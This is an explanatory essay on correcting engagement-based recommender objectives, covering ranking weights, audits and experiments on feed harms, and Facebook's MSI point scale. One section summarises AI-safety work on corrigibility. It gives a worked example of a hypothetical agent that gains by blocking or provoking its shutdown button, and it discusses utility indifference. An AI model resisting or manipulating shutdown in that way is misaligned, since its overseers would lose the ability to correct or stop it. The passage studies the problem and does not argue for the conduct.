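# Correcting a recommender system whose objective the business depends on

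## How a recommender's objective works and what correcting it means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each user of a service. Recommender systems choose most of what people see on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023), largely by predicting which items each person will click, like, comment on, share or watch to the end. Such measurable activity is usually called engagement. The operator, meaning the company that runs the system and has the technical power to change it, makes money from engagement by selling advertising.

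Researchers, journalists, regulators or the operator's own staff sometimes find that a feed does harm, for instance by showing diet video after diet video to someone with an eating disorder. The technical correction can be as small as changing one number in a configuration file. Whether the operator makes the change, and whether it is still in place a year later, depends on how much of the business relies on the old number.

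### From candidates to a sorted feed

A large service holds far too many items to score them all at every visit. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the usual solution, in which a first stage retrieves a limited set of candidates, a second stage scores them, and further layers apply safety rules and content policy. Twitter reported in 2023 that the first stage of its feed selected about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions.

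For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this particular viewer will take each of several actions. The ranking formula multiplies every probability by a weight, a number that the operator sets, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The system then sorts the candidates by score, highest first. X gives the same formula in the documentation of its current feed.

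An invented example shows how much the weights matter. The model predicts a 10% chance that one viewer will like post A and a 1% chance that they will comment on it. For post B, the same viewer's chances are 4% for a like and 3% for a comment. A like has weight 1 throughout.

| Weight of a comment | Score of post A | Score of post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | tie |
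| 30 | 0.40 | 0.94 | B |

The posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same in every row. Post A leads by 6 percentage points on likes and post B by 2 points on comments, so B overtakes A once a comment is worth more than 6 ÷ 2 = 3 likes. Only the ratio between the weights affects the order, because doubling both weights would double both scores. If post B is provocative and draws angry replies, an operator that gives comments a weight of 30 will still show it first to every viewer with similar predictions.

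Real formulas have the same shape but many more terms. In August 2026 X published the code of its main feed, including the parameters that weight the different signals, according to the TechCrunch report carried in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty predicted actions in that code. A like had weight 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234. The code then adjusts the sum. For example, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 75%.

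As JOPR points out, the formula's weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. Readers of the code soon misread it by dividing 234, the size of the report weight, by 0.5, the like weight, and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are low. If the model gives a post a 5% chance of a like and a 0.01% chance of a report, the like term contributes 0.025 and the report term −0.023, and the two nearly cancel. A large weight may only compensate for an action's rarity, so nobody can infer an operator's priorities from the weights without knowing how common each action is.

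Operators change these weights often. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter kept its weights apart from the rest of the code because it adjusted them so frequently. X has continued to adjust them. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows each release, traced X's weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 through three intermediate values to −55.72 in December. The first two steps were increases of exactly ten per cent, which suggests that someone set them by hand rather than calculating them.

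The correct weights are also unknown. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day of discussion among researchers and staff from seven large platforms. Platforms want to know which weights bring the most people back over the long run, but the participants knew of no agreed method for finding them. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and observational data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users. An operator's claim that its present weights are the best commercially is therefore an estimate.

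### The four places where an objective sits

An objective is the quantity an operator builds a system to maximise. It appears in at least four places, which different people control: the ranking weights, the training labels, the metrics used to decide launches, and the company's goals for growth and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar hierarchy, from company goals down to the ranking function, but they divide launch metrics into short-run and long-run ones and do not treat labels as a separate level. Labels are listed separately here because changing them can alter a feed even when every weight stays the same.

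Training labels are the recorded outcomes a model learns from. A model that predicts comments needs a rule for what counts as a comment. If the rule counts one-word replies, stickers or insults, the predicted probability includes them too, and changing the weight on that prediction cannot separate them from other comments. Companies argue internally about such rules. For example, the internal Facebook documents that Gizmodo published in 2022 include an open forum on whether a sticker in a comment should count as less meaningful. Labels can also record something other than engagement. An operator can ask a sample of users what they thought of a post and train a model to predict their answers.

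Operators use launch metrics to decide which changes reach the public. Engineers constantly propose new weights, models and candidate sources, and nobody can work out the effect of a change from the formula alone. Narayanan observed that when Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by between two and four, their reach could have grown by less or more than that, because users react to what they see and the system reacts to them. So operators run an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the changed system and others keep the old one. They decide whether to launch the change by comparing the two groups on the metrics they have chosen, such as clicks, posts viewed or quality scores. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these tests typically last one to two weeks.

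Some effects take longer to appear. To measure them, an operator keeps a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old system after a launch, and compares them with everyone else over months. Teams often have goals that are measured this way over 6 to 12 months. An operator may also choose guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set amount. Suppose a proposal cuts views of bullying posts by 8% but lowers the number of times people open the app by 0.3%. If the guardrail allows a fall of only 0.1%, the proposal fails despite the cut in bullying views.

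Company goals sit above all this and include revenue, the number of daily users, and sessions (the number of times users open the app). They can also include measures of harm, such as the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. Quality measures appear at every level of the hierarchy that Cunningham and colleagues describe, so the system doesn't require an operator to count engagement alone.

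### Why revenue follows time and sessions

A feed earns money by placing advertisements between posts, so its revenue depends on how much people scroll. Suppose a service has one million daily users who each open the app five times a day and scroll past 40 posts each time, with one advertisement for every ten posts. It shows 20 million advertisements a day and, at $5 per thousand, earns $100,000. If a correction reduces sessions by 1% and changes nothing else, the operator loses $1,000 a day. With two billion users, the loss is $2 million a day, or about $730 million a year. In practice, advertisement prices change, and advertisers may pay more to appear beside better posts. But a drop in sessions appears on a dashboard within days, while any increase in price would be gradual and have many possible causes.

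Companies generally tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these stand for attention they can sell, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In any single decision, though, that is rarely the only motive. YouTube's move from counting clicks to counting watch time in about 2012 has two plausible explanations. Gamba and colleagues note that the change penalised misleading thumbnails and also matched advertising impressions more closely.

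Experiments that remove engagement ranking show roughly how much use depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several in which a platform gave some users a roughly chronological feed. In a test that Facebook ran in or before 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020 the average decline over three months was 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These declines explain why operators treat ranking as part of the business. However, the experiments compare the full production system, including all its quality terms, with something close to no ranking, so they are little help in estimating how much a modest correction would reduce use. They also measure effects only on people who read feeds, not on those who write for them.

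### How one change undoes another

Suppose the operator in the invented example traces a harm to posts like B and cuts the weight of a comment from 30 to 2. Post A now scores 0.12 and post B 0.10, so the correction works. A few months later, another team widens the label for comments to include stickers and one-word replies, which raises the predicted chance of a comment from 1% to 1.5% for A and from 3% to 6% for B. A now scores 0.13 and B 0.16, so B ranks above A again even though the weight of a comment is still 2.

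The same kind of accident can happen with demotion, which lowers an item's rank without removing it. Suppose a comment has weight 5, so that A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.19, and the operator halves B's score because a classifier marks it as low quality. B drops to 0.095, below A. If someone later raises the weight of a comment to 30, A scores 0.40, and B scores 0.94 before the demotion and 0.47 after it. B now ranks above A either way, so the demotion is still in force but no longer affects the order.

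Launch metrics can undo a correction more slowly. If every new proposal must still show a rise in comments, the proposals that pass over the following year will tend to bring comment-heavy posts back, perhaps by adding a new source of candidates or a small bonus, even if no one decides to reverse the correction. Company goals act more directly. When a quarter's session figures are disappointing, executives look for recent changes that lowered them, and the quickest remedy is a rollback, which means withdrawing or weakening a change after its launch.

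A correction that starts at the top can fail if nobody changes the ranking system. A chief executive may announce that the company now cares about time well spent, but the feed will sort posts exactly as before until somebody turns that goal into labels, weights and launch criteria.

### Corrigibility, and practical corrigibility

In the AI safety paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They list four minimum requirements. The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct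 it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself.

An agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it by continuing to run with its present goal, so shutdown or a new goal counts as a loss. The obvious repair is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues prove that a badly chosen reward gives the agent a reason either to prevent the press or to cause it. As an invented example, suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. If shutdown is worth 2, the agent expects 6 from doing nothing. It expects 8.2 from interfering with the button, if that cuts the chance of a press to 10% and subtracts 1 from the total. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 from doing nothing and 18 from provoking the programmers, if that raises the chance of a press to 90% and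 again subtracts 1. The agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a press only if shutdown is worth the same as normal operation, which is 10 here.

That balance, known as utility indifference, is a partial solution because an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Carey and Everitt concluded in *Human Control* (2023) that none of the algorithms proposed by then met all of the 2015 criteria. Soares and colleagues also set out five formal conditions for the shutdown problem. The agent must shut down on command, not block the button, not cause anyone to press it, build only successors that obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method that meets four of these conditions and an extension that addresses the one on successors.

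A feed ranker does not pose the corrigibility problem that Soares and colleagues defined in 2015. It estimates probabilities, multiplies them by weights, adds the results and sorts posts by the total. No ordering of posts can stop an engineer from editing a weight. Soares and colleagues contrasted the agents they worried about with ordinary software, which people can simply stop and modify when they discover a bug, and a feed ranker belongs with the ordinary software.

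The harder part of correcting a recommender lies outside its code. Practical corrigibility is the degree to which people can correct a deployed system, given the staff, incentives and institutions around it. Unlike corrigibility in the original sense, it is a property of the system and its surroundings together, and it comes in degrees. One can judge it by how long an operator takes to act after learning of a harm, how much of the harm the change removes, and whether the change is still in force a year or two later. A recommender may do badly on all three measures even if any engineer could fix its code in an afternoon.

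Any resistance to correcting a recommender comes from people and markets. A team whose yearly goal is to increase sessions has a reason to oppose a change that lowers them. Users add to the pressure without meaning to. In a 2018 presentation published by Gizmodo, a Facebook employee wrote that usage drops immediately wherever the company switches ranking off, but also argued that ranking had devalued friendships and helped bad content spread. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Publishers and creators who have built their work around the old weights complain when a change reduces their reach. Investors watch the same numbers as the product teams. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has for years warned them in its financial filings that lower engagement could seriously harm its revenue. In February 2022, the company lost hundreds of billions of dollars in market value on reports that its count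 of active users had fallen for the first time.

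## Finding out whether the objective causes the harm

Before correcting an objective, someone has to show that it is causing the harm. A feed full of angry political posts has at least three possible explanations. The viewer may enjoy such posts and follow the people who write them. People may be writing little else that month. Or the ranking formula may be placing those posts above others the viewer would rather read. Changing the formula's weights addresses the third cause but does little about the other two.

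The cause of a harm is easy to mistake. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through outside links and their own subscriptions, although the site's recommendations already had a reputation for leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to such videos. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recount this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

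Separating the causes requires a comparison that changes the ranking while keeping the person and the available posts the same. Because a production feed combines engagement predictions with demotions and safety rules, evidence against the ranking as a whole does not show that the weight given to comments is at fault. The available posts also soon change, because people who write for an audience learn what the formula rewards. Facebook's own staff concluded that this had happened with meaningful social interactions (MSI), the engagement score that its feed maximised from 2018.

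### Test accounts

One way to exclude the influence of a real viewer's tastes is to test the recommender with a fictitious user. In 2019 Facebook researchers created a profile for "Carol Smith", an invented conservative woman interested in politics, parenting and Christianity. Within two days Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers, according to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Fed Its Own Researchers QAnon Garbage*, which summarises a report by NBC. Within a week the recommendations covered several kinds of conspiracy theory. The researchers called their internal report "Carol's Journey to QAnon".

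The recommender suggested QAnon groups to Carol even though she had shown no interest in QAnon. This is strong evidence about one account, but it doesn't show how many real women with Carol's interests received the same suggestions, or how many joined. The evidence also concerns the tool that recommends groups, which is separate from the formula that sorts the feed.

Outsiders can use the method too, and on a larger scale. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 completed runs with automated accounts over 27 weeks. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party on its first day, then whatever TikTok's main feed served for the next six days. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more material that matched their training than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Democratic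 accounts saw attacks on their own party at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for Republican accounts.

To test whether popularity alone could explain the skew, Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of a feed driven only by visible figures such as likes, comments and follower counts. The real skew was substantially larger than the models predicted. They still could not say whether TikTok's rules or the supply of videos produced it, because nobody outside the company can see which videos were available to the recommender but not shown. Another limitation is that automated accounts watch what they are programmed to watch, whereas a person who dislikes a video swipes it away, which changes what comes next.

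### An audit with real users

Milli and colleagues asked real users directly about their tastes. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed before the person saw them. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The participants then read both sets in random order, without labels, and answered questions about every tweet. Both sets were collected for the same person at the same time, so a difference between them comes from the ranking, which was then based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement.

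| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

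The last row matters most for diagnosis. Readers rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower than the chronological feed's, so the ranked feed was not merely finding the angry political tweets that people wanted. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. At least on politics, the feed that increased engagement did not better match what readers said they wanted.

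The researchers also sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's survey answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards opponents. Users' considered tastes account for part of the one-sidedness, so an operator that replaced engagement with survey answers might well make the feed more comfortable without making it less tribal.

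The audit recorded reactions straight after reading, so it does not show whether they lasted, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. But the researchers may also have underestimated the effect they were trying to measure, because years of ranked feeds had already influenced whom people followed and what writers posted, and therefore what appeared in the chronological baseline. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, later compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values they professed, and traced the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself.

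### Facebook switches its ranking off

An operator can go further than any auditor, because it can change the feed and watch what people do. In February 2018 a Facebook researcher switched off feed ranking almost entirely for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the results, which became public through documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed to the US authorities.

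The users in the test hid 50% more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. MSI fell by 20%. People scrolled longer to find something interesting and saw more advertisements, which raised revenue, but the number of sessions was already falling during the test. According to Kantrowitz's newsletter, Big Technology, the researcher had left in place the "integrity pass", a first layer of ranking that puts safety ahead of engagement, yet Facebook's measures of bad content still "shot through the roof".

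Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) treats the revenue figure as evidence against the idea that Facebook ranks its feed purely for profit, but acknowledges that annoyed users might leave in the long run. The drop in sessions makes it more likely that they would leave than stay.

The test shows that a feed without ranking was worse, by Facebook's own measures, than the feed of early 2018. It does not rule out harm from the engagement weights, because the researcher removed them together with nearly everything that had been limiting spam and low-quality pages. To learn what the weight given to comments does, an operator has to change only that weight.

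### The 2020 election experiments

The largest published tests came from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen, consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a feed in reverse chronological order from 24 September to 23 December. These users' time on the services fell by 20% and 10%, according to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the amount of hateful and intolerant content they saw fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

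In a second experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the researchers removed every reshared post from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. Those users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked less, and knew less about current events. In a third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), the researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people.

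All three changes altered what people saw without measurably changing their political attitudes. Participants were as polarised, as trusting of the media and political institutions, and as likely to vote as everyone else.

In a fourth test from the same project, published in July 2026, researchers filtered the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers to remove posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. This cut exposure to those sources by about 70%, but the volunteers' beliefs did not change on any of ten measures. However, UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, notes that such posts made up only about three of the 250 that a Facebook user viewed each day. Removing so few posts for three months would be unlikely to overturn opinions that people had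 formed over decades.

### The emergency changes in the comparison group

An experiment of this kind compares two feeds, so its result depends on how the ordinary feed worked at the time. In early November 2020 Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary ranking changes prepared for a crisis. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that these measures changed the comparison group's feed halfway through the chronological-feed experiment, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on links to more than a thousand news outlets, and found that the share of news views from untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

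Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy material was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. A rough calculation shows how much of that difference the emergency changes could explain. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If the changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, its ordinary level would have been 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78. But they covered only about 51 of the 91 days, which puts the ordinary level nearer 68. On either figure, Facebook's normal ranking still showed a smaller share of untrustworthy material than a chronological feed, but the difference falls from two fifths to between a fifth and a third. The two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, so these figures indicate only the approximate size of the effect.

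The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed only with the ranking Facebook used during their study, as Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports. They agreed that readers should not extend the findings to algorithms from other periods and noted that their paper had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. They stood by its conclusions. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, an academic the project had appointed as its independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

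The reply is fair within its limits, but it includes a concession that matters to anyone deciding whether to correct Facebook's usual objective. The comparison group had an unusually clean feed for about half the experiment. If the ordinary feed does polarize people, a test against the cleaned feed would tend to miss that effect. Bagchi and colleagues add that platforms need not register changes to their algorithms, although academics must register their plans before an experiment. Outsiders still do not know when most of the 63 measures were in place or what effect they had.

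After observing the project for more than 500 hours, Wagner had already made a broader objection, writing that "independence by permission is not independent at all." In his judgement, Meta had largely kept its promises, but outside researchers could study only what they knew to ask for.

### Switching ranking on, and changing only part of it

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested turning ranking on as well as off, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

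Among that quarter, people whom the researchers moved to the ranked feed became more engaged and shifted to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. People who were moved off the ranked feed did not change their views. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Neither switch affected how warmly people felt towards the opposing party.

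This is a good explanation for why Meta's tests found no effect, since some effects of ranking may persist after the ranking is removed. If so, an operator could correct its formula and still leave the earlier influence in users' follow lists. However, the estimates are imprecise. The 5.5-point effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points, and it comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen an unpopular setting and may differ from other users. The experiment also tested X's whole feed, so it cannot separate the effect of engagement weights from the effects of the company's other choices.

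Two further experiments came closer to changing only one factor. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder X's feed for 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down. After ten days, the reordering had changed how people felt about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

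In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 participants. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of widening. The effect was still tiny compared with the variation between individuals, at about 0.03 standard deviations on the researchers' overall index. The extension that reordered the feeds worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened the effect.

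### Facebook's defence

Facebook has long told its critics that its ranking did not cause society's divisions. In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that "polarization started rising in the U.S. before I was born" and that social media was "not the main driver" (Fortune, 2021). When the election experiments came out in 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud, who co-led the academic team, said that this was "not the statement we would make".

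Zuckerberg is probably right that Facebook is not the main driver of polarization. The trend began decades before Facebook, so it must have other causes, and no experiment has found that changing a feed shifts partisan feeling by more than a few degrees.

But an operator deciding whether to change a weight only needs to know whether its present formula makes polarisation worse than an available alternative would, not what the main cause of polarisation is. The work of Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues suggests that the present formula does make it slightly worse. Even a slight effect may be worth removing when it reaches billions of users. The experiments may also miss a larger effect. If a party campaigns more viciously because vicious posts travel further, the campaign reaches every voter, including those whom a researcher has put on a chronological feed, so comparing them with voters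 on the usual feed won't reveal the effect.

Facebook also treated the question as open. In 2021 it began to give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the executive in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits, according to a press article that the U.S. Congress (2021) placed in its records.

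### Compulsive use and distressing content

Most of the good experiments concern politics, so they don't settle whether feeds do harm in general, though people often cite them as if they did. They have little bearing on whether a feed keeps a teenager awake, or keeps showing distressing posts to someone vulnerable to them. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them* (2026) reports, for example, that prosecutors in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta accused the company of failing to address or disclose the dangers of addiction and child sexual exploitation, and questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about policies that might contribute to lost sleep.

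Ranking increases use, but this doesn't show that the use is compulsive, because satisfied users would also spend longer on a better feed. To tell the difference, researchers have to find out whether people tried to stop, regretted the time or lost sleep because of it. Notifications and automatic playback may contribute to compulsive use as much as the order of posts does.

Experiments in which people quit a platform entirely cannot show whether its ranking objective causes the harm, because quitting also removes the friends, notifications and advertisements. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, had people deactivate Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election and found that their well-being rose while their political knowledge fell. When Gauthier and Stray's teams changed only the feed, they found no effect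 on well-being.

That is reassuring about the average adult, who is unlikely to be the one harmed by distressing content. Suppose a feed sends one user in 200 into a long run of self-harm videos and lowers that person's well-being by one standard deviation. That would be a disaster, but average well-being across all users would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the polarisation effect that Stray and colleagues needed thousands of participants to detect. Real exposure can also be lopsided. In the 2026 study of untrustworthy sources, 23% of Facebook accounts received nearly 80% of the material from those sources, which made up 1.1% of what the median user saw.

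An operator looking for this kind of harm should therefore begin with the users who receive most of the material. It can count how often each one sees the same kind of distressing post, check whether a different ranking shortens runs of such posts, and ask these users how they are. Outsiders can compare rankings using test accounts, but only the operator has the records needed to count how often each user sees these posts.

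### Missing measures and unwelcome research

Companies often lack the numbers they would need. Meta counted a source as untrustworthy only after its fact-checking partners had caught it twice, and in January 2020 those partners published roughly 300 checks in the United States. Software then applied their verdicts to copies and near-copies. Anything the checkers missed counted as trustworthy. UTS cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so it no longer has the means to repeat its own experiment there.

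Executives also decide how much proof is enough. In a deposition that the New Mexico jury saw, Zuckerberg discussed filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and said he had not found the anecdotal examples to be "clear evidence that this was going to be harmful", according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*. Asking for better evidence is reasonable if the company then collects it.

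Studying harm is risky for a company, because a study that finds it can later appear in a newspaper or a courtroom. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported from leaked documents that Meta's own research had found that Instagram harmed teenage girls. Zuckerberg then asked his senior managers whether the company should stop researching mental-health harms to its users, as Hughes and Swift report in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (2026). In an email to Clegg and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, he wrote that Apple did not seem to study such things, according to 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*. The email was unsealed in the New Mexico case.

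The managers discussed handing sensitive studies to outside firms, disbanding some of the teams and restricting who could see the results. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* reports that they favoured centralising access. Meta says that it remains committed to transparent research, and the exchange doesn't prove that it stopped looking. Still, any operator in the same position would see that if it never runs a study, it has no damaging document to disclose and can truthfully say that it knows of no evidence. Restricting access may also keep the findings from the engineers who set the ranking weights.

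## Changing the weights: Facebook's feed from 2018 to 2020

Facebook has left a fuller record than any other operator of adopting an objective, learning that it did harm and then adjusting its weights one by one. It introduced MSI in January 2018 and was still changing the weights in late 2020. Most of the evidence comes from the more than 1,300 internal documents that Haugen disclosed. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists those that Gizmodo has published, including about fifteen notes on MSI.

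### Why Facebook wrote a new objective

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less. Original posts, such as a photo and paragraph about a dog that has died, had been declining for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. According to Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. The teams that studied the decline never established its cause, but they suspected that video and other professional content had replaced posts by ordinary people.

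In January 2018 Zuckerberg changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research finding that watching passively was worse for well-being than contact with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. In a training video, an employee also gave staff a commercial reason for the change, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

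The two motives were compatible, since people may keep using a feed they find worthwhile. But Facebook had to define "meaningful" numerically, and it wanted a definition that would reverse the decline in comments and original posts.

### The point scale

The ranking team had little more than a month to choose the numbers. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write. In December 2017 they settled on this scale for the first half of 2018:

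| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare with no text added | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A significant comment needed at least five tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Hagey and Horwitz give the same values except for event replies, which they put at 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

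The closeness multipliers fit the stated aim of bringing friends together, but they were too weak to offset the points for comments. The scale did not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones, so a six-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times the basic value of a like.

Facebook gave a bare reshare five times the points of a like, even though its own survey also gave reason to doubt that weight. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, because the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts and comments.

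A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was no "sea change", since the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said significant research had gone into it and that the company had run three tests of the scale at different strengths before launch. But such tests measure only how readers respond, not how publishers do.

### Early results

MSI did much of what the business needed. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. A November 2019 internal review, which Metz saw, also credited it with raising revenue. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the 2019 review recorded an increase in the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both could be true, because the feed is only part of Facebook.

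Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

The objective also hurt the business in some places. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook on Android phones each day. They could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook was using such a mixture in 11 countries. Early the next year, the ranking team concluded that maximising MSI no longer increased sessions effectively anywhere, and that better ranking of public content would increase them more.

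### Publishers and parties adapt

Facebook had warned publishers that they would lose traffic, and many did. Compared with the previous six months, traffic in the first half of 2018 was down 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to a senior Facebook official about the posts that still did well. BuzzFeed's list of things that white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its news videos and articles on self-care and animals. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

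Peretti wanted his traffic back, so his email would be weak evidence by itself. Facebook's researchers checked, and in November 2018 one of them found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. This is only a correlation, and important news may attract both clicks and angry comments whatever the ranking formula does. But even without knowing the cause, a publisher can see that the posts people fight over get more clicks, and commission more of them. The researcher expected some publishers to do that "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

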